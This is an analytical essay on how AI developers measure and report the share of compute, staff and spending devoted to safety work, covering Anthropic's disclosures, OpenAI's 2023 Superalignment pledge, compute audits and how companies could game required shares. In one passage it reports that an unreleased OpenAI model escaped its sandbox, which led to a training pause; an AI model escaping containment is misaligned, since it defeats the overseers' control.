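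The laboratory could count work as safety work based on its purpose, its effect, whether the laboratory would have done it without any concern for safety, or which team did it. The table applies the first three rules, which depend on the work itself. It omits the team rule because that result depends on the organisation chart.

| Work | Units | By purpose | By effect | By what safety concerns added |
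|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for helpfulness | 60 | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| Refusal training and classifiers | 40 | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| Launch testing | 20 | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| Alignment of future systems | 10 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Safety share | | 13% | 7% | 1% |

**By purpose.** Under this rule, work belongs in N if the people who started it wanted to make the model safer or better aligned. Ouyang and colleagues count a model as aligned when it acts as the user intends, which includes following instructions. On that definition, all 130 units count and the share is 13%. If the laboratory counts only work meant to prevent harm, the 60 units of RLHF drop out and the share falls to 7%.

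An auditor can look up a project's stated purpose before the work begins, but companies write these statements themselves. Ouyang and colleagues note that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data to suit their own products rather than to advance alignment. Under this rule, two teams could therefore run the same code on the same data, and only one of them would add to N. A team that tries to make a model safer but only makes it better at writing software still gets full credit.

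Work can be classified **by its effect**, regardless of motive. Dean and Larsen use a strict version of this rule, counting any compute that improves capability as capability compute. This includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and using AI internally for any of these. RLHF for helpfulness counts as capability work. If refusals, classifiers and launch tests add almost nothing to capability, the invented laboratory's safety share is 7%.

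The strict version suits the cap that Dean and Larsen propose. A company could evade the cap by labelling capability research as something else, so Dean and Larsen would count doubtful cases as capability research. They would also have each company describe a random sample of its non-capability projects, perhaps 30 at a time, so that readers could look for mislabelled ones.

The rule has serious faults as a measure of safety effort. Suppose 10 units of research on how models deceive people also produce a trick that makes training slightly faster. The rule then removes all 10 units from N, the non-capability part of R&D, however much they did for safety. A company that wanted a high share would therefore avoid the safety research most closely tied to how its models work, because that research is most likely to have useful side effects. Plenty of other work neither affects capability nor improves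 safety, so N is at best an upper limit on safety work.

The threshold is also hard to keep consistent. Dean and Larsen refer to "any positive" effect in one definition, but describe non-capability R&D as having "minimal" side effects on capability, and safety-related internal inference as having no "significant" ones. The difference matters for launch testing, because test results show developers where a model is weak, which helps them improve the next one. If any positive effect is enough to exclude work from the safety total, the invented laboratory can't count those 20 units and its share falls to 5%. If only significant effects matter, it can probably still count them.

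The AI Futures Project, which expects most research to mix safety and capability, suggests a way to soften the rule. Auditors would check that the compute was going to safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using any capability insights in its leading models. The government would then adjust the required minimum to allow for those gains. This avoids disqualifying 10 units of good research because of one small trick. But the auditors would have to put a value on ideas that the company has not used yet and knows much more about than they do.

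**By what safety concerns added.** This rule counts only the work that an otherwise identical laboratory would not do if it cared only about profit. It comes closest to measuring what the laboratory sacrifices for safety. If the profit-only laboratory would also do all the RLHF, refusal training, classifiers and launch testing, only the 10 units on future systems count, and the share is 1%.

That figure is probably too low, because it treats each kind of work as all or nothing. The twin might spend 30 units on refusals and classifiers, compared with the laboratory's 40, and 15 on launch testing, compared with the laboratory's 20. The difference would be 15 units, and adding the research on future systems would bring the share to 2.5%. But nobody can observe the twin. RLHF is one of the most familiar techniques in the field, yet people who knew its history well couldn't agree on what would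 have happened without it. An auditor would have to settle the same kind of question for hundreds of projects.

The rule also has a perverse effect when safety becomes profitable. Ouyang and colleagues wanted methods with a low alignment tax because companies might not adopt methods with a high one. If a method had no tax and customers liked it, every developer would adopt it, but none would get credit for it under this rule. If customers or courts began to demand better misuse filters, the public might become much safer while every company's safety share fell.

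The simplest rule is to count by team, including everyone in the safety department and nobody else. This requires only a payroll or a record of which chips each team used, and the figures are comparable over time if the company never reorganises. Glass.ai's search used a rough version of this rule, although it also looked beyond the obvious job titles.

Companies reorganise, and RLHF has changed departments. Christiano recalls that some members of his team at OpenAI began applying its results to products, and that this effort later became a separate team. A rule that counts safety work by team would have removed these people from N on the day of the split, though they were doing the same kind of work. In the invented laboratory, the share is 13% if one safety department does all four kinds of work. It drops to 7% if RLHF moves to the product division, and to 1% if refusals, classifiers and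 launch testing follow, even though customers could be using exactly the same model throughout.

Each rule suits a different use. The comparison with a profit-seeking twin is best for judging how much a developer cares about safety, though it gives only a rough estimate. A rule based on effect is better for a cap on capability research. Almost any rule works for tracking one company over time if the company applies it consistently and reports every reorganisation.

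A developer could publish the amounts for each kind of work instead of a single percentage. With the figures 60, 40, 20 and 10, a critic and a developer could each calculate the share they think is right. They would also see that they agree about only 10 of the 130 units and dispute the other 120. How to divide the 60 units between safety and helpfulness would still be a matter of judgment.

### How pollution surveys handle joint costs

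Government statisticians met the same problem long before AI developers did. Official surveys, such as the one the US Census Bureau began in the 1970s, ask manufacturers how much they spend on controlling air and water pollution. Spending on a chimney filter is easy to report, because the filter only removes pollutants. Spending on a new production process is much harder to report, because the process may cut pollution and also save fuel or improve the product.

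The usual solution is to ask companies for the extra cost compared with the equipment they would otherwise have bought. If an ordinary furnace costs $10 million and a cleaner one costs $12 million, a company that buys the cleaner one reports $2 million of pollution control. But if the cleaner furnace also saves $3 million of fuel, a company that cared only about profit would have bought it too, and the correct figure is arguably zero, even though the air is just as clean. After some years, manufacturers may also stop selling the dirtier furnace, leaving the company with no price to subtract.

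The cost of safeguard classifiers can be separated, because a developer could switch them off and see what it saved. The cost of RLHF is harder to separate, because developers no longer sell leading chatbots without some training of this kind, which leaves no current product to use as a baseline. A safety share that covered only the separable items would be much easier to audit, but it would favour a company that put an expensive filter on a badly trained model over one that trained its model well enough to need less filtering.

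## How the choice of total changes the percentage

A developer and its critics could agree on which work counts as safety and still publish different percentages, because they could measure that work as a share of papers, staff, compute or spending. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year: $420 million on R&D compute, $280 million on compute to serve customers, $240 million on 600 employees at $400,000 each, and $60 million on everything else. Half of the employees do research, and 48 of these researchers work on safety. They use 6% of the R&D compute and write 20 of the company's 40 published papers.

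| Total | Safety work | Whole | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| Research staff | 48 | 300 | 16% |
| R&D spending (compute and research staff) | $44.4 million | $540 million | 8.2% |
| All staff | 48 | 600 | 8% |
| R&D compute | $25.2 million | $420 million | 6% |
| All spending | $44.4 million | $1,000 million | 4.4% |
| All compute | $25.2 million | $700 million | 3.6% |

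The company's press office could accurately quote 50%, and a critic could accurately quote 3.6%. The proposal that developers spend a third of their R&D budgets on safety uses the total in the third row, and this company would have to roughly quadruple its safety spending to comply. Anthropic's 6% uses the total in the fifth row. It isn't directly comparable to the one third, because it is a share of compute alone, while the one third is a share of compute and salaries together.

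### Anthropic's week in July

Anthropic published its compute figures on 17 September 2026 with several caveats besides its rule for work that helps safety and capability equally. Infobae reports that, according to the company, safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements. Anthropic also expects its numbers would change if companies coordinated to slow development of more capable models.

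These caveats did not prevent confusion over the total. If the July week were typical, 6% of R&D compute would have cost roughly $350 million in the first half of 2026. Ghaffary, writing for Bloomberg, reported the share as 6 to 12% of the company's computing resources, which would have cost between $537 million and $1.07 billion.

A reader who took Bloomberg's phrase "safety monitoring" literally would also think that Anthropic uses up to an eighth of its chips to watch its models in use, and would learn nothing about Anthropic's research.

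Press accounts also disagree on whether the 12% is the safety share of AI-driven R&D or the size of that R&D. The two readings have quite different implications:

- If 12% is a safety share, AI agents can have directed at most about half of the R&D compute, since 12% of anything larger would exceed the 6% for the whole. If they directed a quarter of it, safety took 4% of the remaining three quarters.
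- If 12% is the size of AI-driven R&D, safety's share of that work could be anything from zero to about a half.

The first reading would be mildly reassuring, because it would mean that Anthropic's agents work on safety more than the company's research as a whole does. The second, which EconoTimes gives, takes 12% as the size of AI-driven R&D and would leave open whether the agents work on safety at all. The safety reading remains more likely, because the EconoTimes article appeared more than a month after the disclosure. But the second reading isn't absurd, since the same article says Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and a company would need to know that share to limit it.

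### Counting people

Glass.ai's 3.4% is a share of the whole staff of four laboratories, more than 11,000 people. Of the 373 safety staff it counted, 119 worked at Anthropic. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned summary of the column that published the count, puts OpenAI at around 200 and xAI at two or three. That leaves about 50 for Google DeepMind.

Readers can learn very little about the smallest team from a single percentage for four companies. If xAI dismissed its two or three safety staff, the combined figure would still round to 3.4%. Mentat makes a related complaint about counting a team of two or three and one of about 200 as the same kind of thing without defining what the count measures.

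If the laboratories are right that the count misses many people, and the true number is twice as high, the share rises to 6.8%, which is still small. But the total is also disputable, because it includes sales, legal and office staff. If only half of the 11,000 do research or engineering, the original 373 make up 6.8% of that half, and a doubled count makes up 13.6%. Both adjustments are guesses, but neither is far-fetched, and together they quadruple the share.

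Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that investment in safety roles looked like a rounding error beside the money that goes into making systems more powerful. She based this on a count of people, which can show that safety staff are a small minority of employees but not how much money goes to either side. Most of the money for building models buys compute, and many employees outside the safety teams do work unrelated to making models more powerful. She may well be right about the imbalance, since safety research usually uses little compute, but a headcount is the wrong evidence for it.

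A headcount also leaves out the chips that each person controls. A safety researcher with a laptop and one with a thousand chips each count as one person. AI agents are making this omission worse, because Anthropic's 119 safety staff could be directing very few or a great many of the company's roughly 30,000 agents. As agents take over more of the work, spending on research will probably move from salaries to compute, and a share of staff will cover less of what a laboratory does.

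### Counting publications

Papers and blog posts are easier to find than payrolls, and anyone can recount them. One count, posted on the forum LessWrong, covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog between 2016 and 2025, 86 from Anthropic's between 2021 and 2025, and 233 papers that Google DeepMind had listed since 2023. One of Google's Gemini models estimated from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded the safety estimates to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the safety share changed over time.

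Contrary to the companies' reputations, OpenAI's share was rising, Google DeepMind's was rising slightly, and Anthropic's was clearly falling. The author concluded that Anthropic's standing as the safety company was mostly a product of 2023, though the companies' 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did.

Readers of the post soon noticed that the count did not appear to cover a separate blog where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research. One reader had a Claude model list 15 examples of the missing items. If 40 of the 86 Anthropic posts were about safety, the share would be 47%, and adding 15 safety posts to both the numerator and the total would raise it to 54%. If most of the missing posts are recent, the omission would also lower the end of the curve, and at least part of Anthropic's decline would come from the choice of web page. The author accepted that a second version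 should include the other blog.

A more complete list of publications would still give a misleading total. Laboratories publish a good deal of safety work but rarely publish research that helps improve their leading models, because competitors would use it, so the safety share looks too high. Google DeepMind has the opposite problem, because its many papers on applying AI to science lower its safety share but don't show how it divides its work on language models. A blog post on a company's front page is also not equivalent to an entry in a paper index, and the count gives a month's work by two people the same weight as a year's work by fifty.

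The measure is therefore a poor guide to how much effort a company puts into safety. It does show how much safety research other people can read, which is worth knowing because a finding that one laboratory publishes can help the others.

### One set of chips, several shares

Compute avoids some of these problems because a company can log how it uses every chip-hour. But even a complete log can give several different safety shares. In Dean and Larsen's proposal, an invented company uses 64% of its compute for capability R&D, 4% for other R&D and 4% for safeguard classifiers. The table is based on the generous assumption that all of the other R&D is safety research. Its last column uses Dean and Larsen's figures for the same company under a cap on capability R&D.

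| What counts as safety | Total | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other R&D | All compute | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D | R&D compute | 5.9% | 37% |
| Other R&D and classifiers | All compute | 8% | 22% |
| Other R&D and classifiers | R&D compute and classifiers | 11% | 54% |

Without the cap, the company could report anything from 4% to 11% from the same logs. The cap widens the range. Other R&D grows by a factor of 2.75, but its share of R&D compute grows more than sixfold because capability R&D falls from 64% of all compute to 19%. A company in this position could announce that over a third of its R&D compute goes to safety, even though safety research uses only 11% of its chips.

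Some choices change the percentage only slightly. If the company leaves out its idle chips, which are 7% of the total, its 4% of all compute becomes 4.3%. If it counts the 2% for customer traffic that it trains on as capability R&D, the 5.9% becomes 5.7%. Internal use of models is a bigger uncertainty. It includes evaluations, coding agents and the practice attempts that models make during training, and Dean and Larsen divide it into capability and safety work. Their example doesn't list it separately, so it is presumably part of the two R&D slices. Coding agents can work on either kind of project, so a company could change its share noticeably by how it classifies them.

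### How much of the spending is research

A share of R&D compute doesn't show how much of a company's spending goes to R&D compute, which varies a good deal between companies. Epoch AI divided the spending of three developers into R&D compute, inference, staff and other costs. It estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent about 42% of its 2025 total on R&D compute and 28% on inference. MiniMax spent 45% on R&D compute and 12% on inference, while Z.ai, which had few customers to serve, spent 59% and 3%.

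If each of the three gave 6% of its R&D compute to safety, the same policy would produce these shares, leaving out the cost of safety staff:

| Company and period | R&D compute as a share of compute spending | Safety share of compute spending | Safety share of all spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | 79% | 4.7% | 2.7% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% | 5.7% | 3.5% |

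On the last two measures, Z.ai would look more committed to safety than Anthropic only because it had less business. A company's percentage can also change over time even if its research priorities don't. If Anthropic's inference bill had doubled in 2025 and nothing else had changed, safety compute would have fallen from 2.5% to 2.0% of all spending.

Figures from Anthropic's share prospectus lead to a similar result for the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use made up 66% of the compute bill. The share would be 73% if all compute spending that did not go to serving customers went to these uses. Anthropic's 6% of R&D compute would then be 4.0% to 4.4% of its total compute spending, assuming that the July week was typical and that spending is proportional to chip-hours.

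Outsiders face the same difficulty when they try to convert the percentage into an amount of compute. Epoch AI also estimates how much compute OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI use, but its total for each developer combines R&D with inference. Multiplying Anthropic's total by 6% would overstate its safety compute by roughly 40 to 50%, if the split between R&D and inference is similar for chips and dollars.

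An advantage of measuring in dollars is that spending on people and chips can be added together. If one company hires 20 researchers to read transcripts and another spends the same amount on automated tests, their financial effort is equal, but only a share of spending shows this. R&D spending is a better total for this purpose than all spending because it does not change whenever the company gains customers. But few developers publish accounts that separate research staff from everyone else. Epoch AI could not even separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

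### A shift without a level

Companies sometimes report a change instead of a share. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and shifted resources towards safety, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it). Such a shift shows a change in priorities, and a pause in training is a large enough sacrifice to be taken seriously. It does not show how much safety work the company did before or does now.

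If a developer said that it had moved 5 to 10% of its compute to safety, safety's new share would still be unclear. It would be 6 to 11% if the developer had started at 1%, and 20 to 25% if it had started at 15%. Some listeners would take 5 to 10% as the new share. The total would also be unclear. At Dean and Larsen's invented company, 5 to 10% of all compute is 5 to 10 units, which would raise safety research from 4 units to between 9 and 14. But 5 to 10% of R&D compute is only 3.4 to 6.8 units, which would raise it to between 7.4 and 10.8. The developer would also have to say how long the move would last, since chips that return to capability research after two weeks add very little over a year.

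Pausing capability R&D raises safety's share of R&D compute even if the amount of safety work stays the same. If the invented company stopped 20 of its 64 units of capability R&D and left the chips idle, safety's share would rise from 5.9% to 8.3%.

At about the same time, OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure is easy to confuse with the company's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute for alignment research, but an overhead is normally a percentage of the compute used by the work being monitored. If the monitoring covers a tenth of a company's compute, a 20% overhead comes to 2% of the new total. If it covers half, the figure is 9%, and if it covers everything, the figure is 17%, which is still below 20% because the monitoring adds to the total.

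### Whether the trend is more reliable

Supporters of safety shares can reply that a company's trend is still informative if the company keeps to one definition and one total. The direction of Anthropic's figure would then matter more than whether the right figure is 3.6% or 6%. Soni reports that Anthropic plans to publish its new measures regularly, and Wheatley notes that the company has described its methods in detail so that other laboratories can use them.

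A fixed definition prevents the easiest trick, which is to switch to whichever total looks best that year. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) offers a standard definition on which reasonable experts should largely agree, even where they disagree about how much a particular activity helps capability. The definition is strict, because Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capability work than miss real capability research. They also point out that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capability work. The safety share would then be zero every year, so consistency alone is not enough.

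Westover and Sheffield's definition is better suited to limiting capability research than to tracking trends in safety research. They treat activities that need little compute as negligible, which makes sense if the aim is to slow down large experiments. But if a company closed a team that studies models by hand, a trend measured in compute would hardly change.

A laboratory's safety share can also change when its priorities have not. Suppose AI agents direct a quarter of its R&D compute and people direct the rest. If safety gets 12% of the agents' compute and 4% of the people's, the overall share is 6%. If agents come to direct half of the compute and both percentages stay the same, the overall share rises to 8%. The laboratory would report that its safety share had grown by a third, although neither its people nor its agents had shifted compute toward safety. Because agents are taking on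 more research every month, this is probably a bigger problem for Anthropic's figures than any dispute over definitions.

Growth in compute can move the share the other way, and cuts to capability research can raise it sharply. Suppose the cap took effect at Dean and Larsen's invented company, but all the freed chips went to customers and none to safety. Other R&D would stay at 4% of all compute, while its share of R&D compute would rise from 5.9% to 17%. Safety would appear to nearly triple in one series and stay flat in the other, even though each series kept a fixed definition.

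Dean and Larsen argue that stronger auditing could keep measurement error in compute disclosures to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead. If that means 6% of all compute, the disclosures would be accurate enough to check whether capability R&D has fallen from 64% to 19%, but far too rough to confirm that safety research has risen from 4% to 6%.

The reply works best for large changes over several months at a company whose mix of work is fairly stable. If Anthropic's 6% fell to 2% over a year in which its training schedule and use of agents had barely changed, the company would need to explain the drop. In 2026 no leading laboratory is that stable. A developer could make the trend much easier to interpret by publishing safety chip-hours and total chip-hours separately, with separate lines for work directed by people and work directed by agents. Outsiders could then see whether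 a rising percentage came from more safety work or from a smaller total.

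## What happens when a share becomes a promise or a rule

Much of the trouble with safety shares comes from loose definitions. A developer or a regulator could write tighter ones that specify which work counts, the total the share is measured against and the period it covers, and could let outsiders check the result. When OpenAI made the best-known promise of a safety share, it named a purpose and a four-year period but gave no figure for the total, no schedule and no way for outsiders to check. About a year later, the company and its critics disagreed about what it had promised.

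### OpenAI's promise of 2023

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new research team, Superalignment, led by the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the compute promise twice. It first says the company is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", and later that the same 20% will go "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". The team was OpenAI's main research bet, but the company expected many other teams to contribute. It said the team's work was in addition to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer.

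People soon left out the words "secured to date". Leike himself posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported the next day. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which readers could easily take to include chips the company had not yet bought.

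In May 2024, Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received the compute, citing about six people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and these people said the team's budget never came close to 20% of what the company had secured by July 2023. Researchers could also ask for extra "flex" compute between budget rounds, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. By the time the article appeared, Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 people. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

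The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their company shares, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Most said it got worse after Sutskever and other board members tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while one said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. But they all agreed on the main point, and Leike's public complaint fits it.

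OpenAI gave its own account of the pledge that summer, in a letter to US senators who had asked whether the company would honour it. It wrote that it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured "to AI safety over a multi-year period". It said the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, not one team, and that it was still upholding the commitment. Altman posted the same claim.

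A critic of the letter answered that everyone, including people at OpenAI, had understood the compute to be for Superalignment. The critic later granted that OpenAI had promised it to the problem of superintelligence alignment rather than to the team, but thought the company had broken the spirit of the promise by denying the team compute. This later view seems about right. The 2023 announcement supports OpenAI on whether the compute was promised to the team, since OpenAI wrote that it expected others to contribute. It doesn't support the change of purpose. In 2023 OpenAI had listed the safety of current models as separate work, but in 2024 it described the pledge as covering AI safety in general. Under that wider definition, refusal training, launch tests and misuse filters for ChatGPT could all count, so OpenAI may have been able to meet the pledge without changing anything it did.

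### What 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. The wording allows all of these because "compute" can mean a set of chips or the work they do. A fifth of the chips, reserved for four years, provides four times as much work as a fifth of one year's work spread over the same period.

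Both amounts shrink quickly relative to a growing company's compute. Suppose OpenAI's chips could do 100 units of work a year at the time of the pledge, and that this capacity tripled every year. This assumption is reasonable because Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at threefold a year, although capacity may grow at a different rate. In the back-loaded version below, the team gets 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last.

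| Year of the pledge | Total compute | 5 units a year | 20 units a year | Back-loaded | 20% of the current total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5% | 20% | 1% | 20% |
| 2 | 300 | 1.7% | 6.7% | 0.3% | 20% |
| 3 | 900 | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.1% | 20% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 20% |
| Units over four years | 4,000 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 800 |

Someone who heard that the team would get 20% of OpenAI's compute had reason to expect 800 units. On the least generous reading, OpenAI promised only 20 units, or 0.5% of the compute it used over the four years. It could have delivered all 20 at the end by giving the team its entire capacity for less than three days. The four years run until July 2027, so on that reading OpenAI could still keep the promise long after disbanding the team.

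Anthropic's accounts show that the invented numbers are not extreme, though the company made no such pledge. According to Epoch AI, it spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. If it had promised a fixed yearly amount equal to a fifth of its 2023 compute spending, about $87 million, that amount would now be around 0.2% of its compute bill.

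A promise meant to last should therefore refer to the current total, such as "at least 20% of the chip-hours we use in each quarter". Such a promise would cost far more to keep, which may be why companies don't write them this way. OpenAI also didn't state how much compute it had secured, so outsiders couldn't check even the smallest version of its pledge.

### Logs and auditors

The most detailed plan for such checks is Dean and Larsen's "verified compute allocation disclosures," published in November 2026. It has four steps.

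1. **Log.** The company keeps a database of everything that runs on its chips. The entry for a research job records who owns it, the chips and hours it used, its code and its data. It also links to any AI agent that started the job and to any further jobs or agents that the job started. Entries for customer traffic record the account, the model and the amount of text, plus the conversation itself unless the customer has an agreement that forbids keeping it.
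2. **Classify.** AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, using the strict definition under which any benefit to capability counts. They also estimate how much capacity stood idle.
3. **Disclose.** The company publishes the shares with its method, the rates at which it converted one kind of chip into another, an estimate of the error, and any discrepancy that the auditor could not resolve.
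4. **Verify.** A third-party auditor checks the disclosure.

A log of every job and its owner would have settled most of the argument over OpenAI's pledge. An auditor could have added up the compute that the Superalignment team used and the compute that went to superintelligence alignment elsewhere in the company, then divided each by any total the public cared about.

Lifland explains that the auditor must separately establish that the compute it can see went where the company claims, and that the company has no other compute that the auditor can't see. The second is probably easier to establish at some companies than at others. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI, so an auditor could compare their logs with the cloud companies' bills. Google DeepMind presumably uses chips owned by its parent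 company, so the auditor would have no independent supplier to ask.

The first task is harder than it may sound. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists both the amount of compute and its allocation among the things inspectors could verify now or in the near future, but the chips themselves offer little help with allocation. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), even high-end commercial chips such as Nvidia's H100 keep no sealed record of their use, and whoever controls the host machine can reset or forge the counters. An auditor therefore depends on logs from the company's own software, and no chip could record whether an experiment was meant to make a model safer.

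A compute audit needs people who can read the code and question the researchers. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they get access to source code, training data, unreleased models and the responsible staff. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so they are not compute audits, but similar access would help with one. The assessors face limits on what they may publish. For example, Apollo cannot report something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

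In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. If he is right, this is the second time in a few years that OpenAI has delivered a narrower version of a safety promise than people remembered.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about verification and audits before companies make standardised statements about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, tested 61 claims from the public disclosures of 12 developers and found that a reader could directly verify only 21% of them from the information released alongside. Cotra's worry applies less to compute, since chip-hours can at least be counted.

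### Why relabelling is cheaper than reallocating

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments use them for control. People now apply this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to almost any measure that carries a reward or a penalty. Those judged by the measure find ways to change it without changing what it was meant to measure.

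A required safety share is easy to game because relabeling work costs a company much less than changing it. Suppose a company must devote 10% of its R&D compute to safety and currently devotes 6%. To comply by reallocating, it has to take 4% of its R&D compute away from other research. At Anthropic's rate of spending in early 2026, as estimated by Tom's Hardware, that is about $240 million every half-year, plus the value of the lost research. But suppose another 9% of the company's R&D compute goes to work that helps both safety and capability, and the company hasn't been counting any of it as safety. It can then comply by reclassifying less than half of that work, which takes some meetings and a few rewritten project descriptions.

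Researchers who know that safety projects get chips more easily will write the safety benefits into their proposals, often truthfully. A manager who has to classify a borderline project will lean towards the label that helps the company comply. After a year of such decisions, the safety share may have risen by several points even if nobody has lied and the same people are running much the same experiments.

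A company can also comply by shrinking the reported total. Suppose it uses 100 units of R&D compute, 6 of them for safety, and then moves 40 units of capability research to chips that another firm holds. Its own logs now cover only 60 units, so the safety share rises from 6% to 10%, although the company has done no more safety work. Dean and Larsen write that a company could drift into misreporting without explicit deception, either through compute outside the company or through misclassified capability work.

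They do not claim that their four steps would stop this. They think the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to evade it. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure, though they say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal. The accuracy of a disclosure therefore depends partly on what the company stands to gain or lose from it. Anthropic's figure for July 2026 may be fairly reliable because no rule required the company to reach a particular number. A regulator who turned that figure into a minimum would give Anthropic a reason to report it differently.

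A company that uses 6% of its compute for safety and another 9% for mixed work can report 15% by relabelling the mixed work as safety, but a minimum of 25% would still force it to move chips to safety work. Companies are most likely to accept low minimums, which are also the easiest to meet by relabelling alone.

A stricter definition of capability work also helps. Westover and Sheffield want one that still works when companies adjust or reframe their activities to avoid it, though they accept that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect definition. If theirs proves too hard to apply, they suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety research, narrow product development, or both. This would make the rule harder to evade, but dropping the exemption for safety research would leave the disclosure without a safety share.

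### What liability would change

In reply to some of this, supporters of disclosure make the good point that companies behave differently when they can be taken to court over a false figure. Dean and Larsen want developers to publish their compute shares through a channel that punishes misreporting. They would begin with the safety framework that California's law SB 53 requires from large developers, and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties. They expect this to prompt a good deal of internal checking, since a chief executive and board who answer for a number will want to be sure it is true.

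Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), so investors could sue over a materially false statement in its accounts. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that California sued OpenAI the same month, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing models without the necessary safeguards. The state has yet to prove its case, but a developer now has to consider that a prosecutor may read its public statements about safety closely.

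Liability should work well against plain falsehoods, such as a company inventing chip-hours or hiding a data centre from its auditor. It does less to prevent relabelling, because a company that puts a borderline project in the safety column under a vague definition has not said anything false. If OpenAI's pledge had appeared in a securities filing, for example, the company's lawyers could have argued that the four years were not over, that "this effort" meant more than one team, and that nobody had specified a schedule. Liability might even make such promises vaguer, because precise promises are easier to break.

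As a partial answer, Dean and Larsen recommend that each disclosure state explicitly that the company is not misclassifying capability work or doing it on outside compute. This turns a general duty to classify fairly into a specific claim that could turn out to be false, and it gives a manager who knows of a counterexample a reason to speak up. The statement helps most with outside compute, because there are contracts and invoices to find. With borderline research, the company can still defend its classification as a reasonable opinion. Dean and Larsen also concede that, even with liability, executives might deceive the auditor or a group inside the company might mislead its own leadership.

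Liability also can't do much to enforce a promise that a company is free to withdraw. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants federal law to require audits and embedded assessors, because he thinks voluntary measures will never bind every developer. Such a law would at least stop a company from avoiding the audit by withdrawing its promise.

### How much a 6% error matters

Suppose the stronger version of the scheme works as well as Dean and Larsen hope, and their 6% error means six percentage points of all compute. The table applies that error to four figures, the last of which is Anthropic's 6% of R&D compute, converted to a share of all the compute it uses.

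| Figure | Share of all compute | Range with a 6-point error |
|---|---|---|
| Capability R&D at Dean and Larsen's invented company | 64% | 58–70% |
| AI Futures Project's minimum for safety research | 25% | 19–31% |
| Dean and Larsen's cap on capability R&D | 15% | 9–21% |
| Anthropic's safety work in July 2026 | about 4% | 0–10% |

A company that claimed to obey the 15% cap might be using 21%. A company that reported 25% for safety would be devoting at least 19% to it, several times what Anthropic reported. But if a company reported 4%, an auditor could not rule out that it did no safety research, or more than twice as much as it claimed. So the audit works better for the large shares that reformers want to impose than for the small ones that developers have published.

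Averaging more frequent reports reduces only random errors. Across 26 fortnightly disclosures, it would shrink a random 6-point error to a little over 1 point. But a company under pressure to show more safety work will count most borderline work as safety work in every report, and averaging does not remove that bias.

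## Whether more safety input produces more safety

Even a perfectly audited share measures only inputs. Devoting more chips and staff to safety probably lowers the risk on average, but a developer's share can still fall while its models become safer, or rise while they become more dangerous.

### From resources to lower risk

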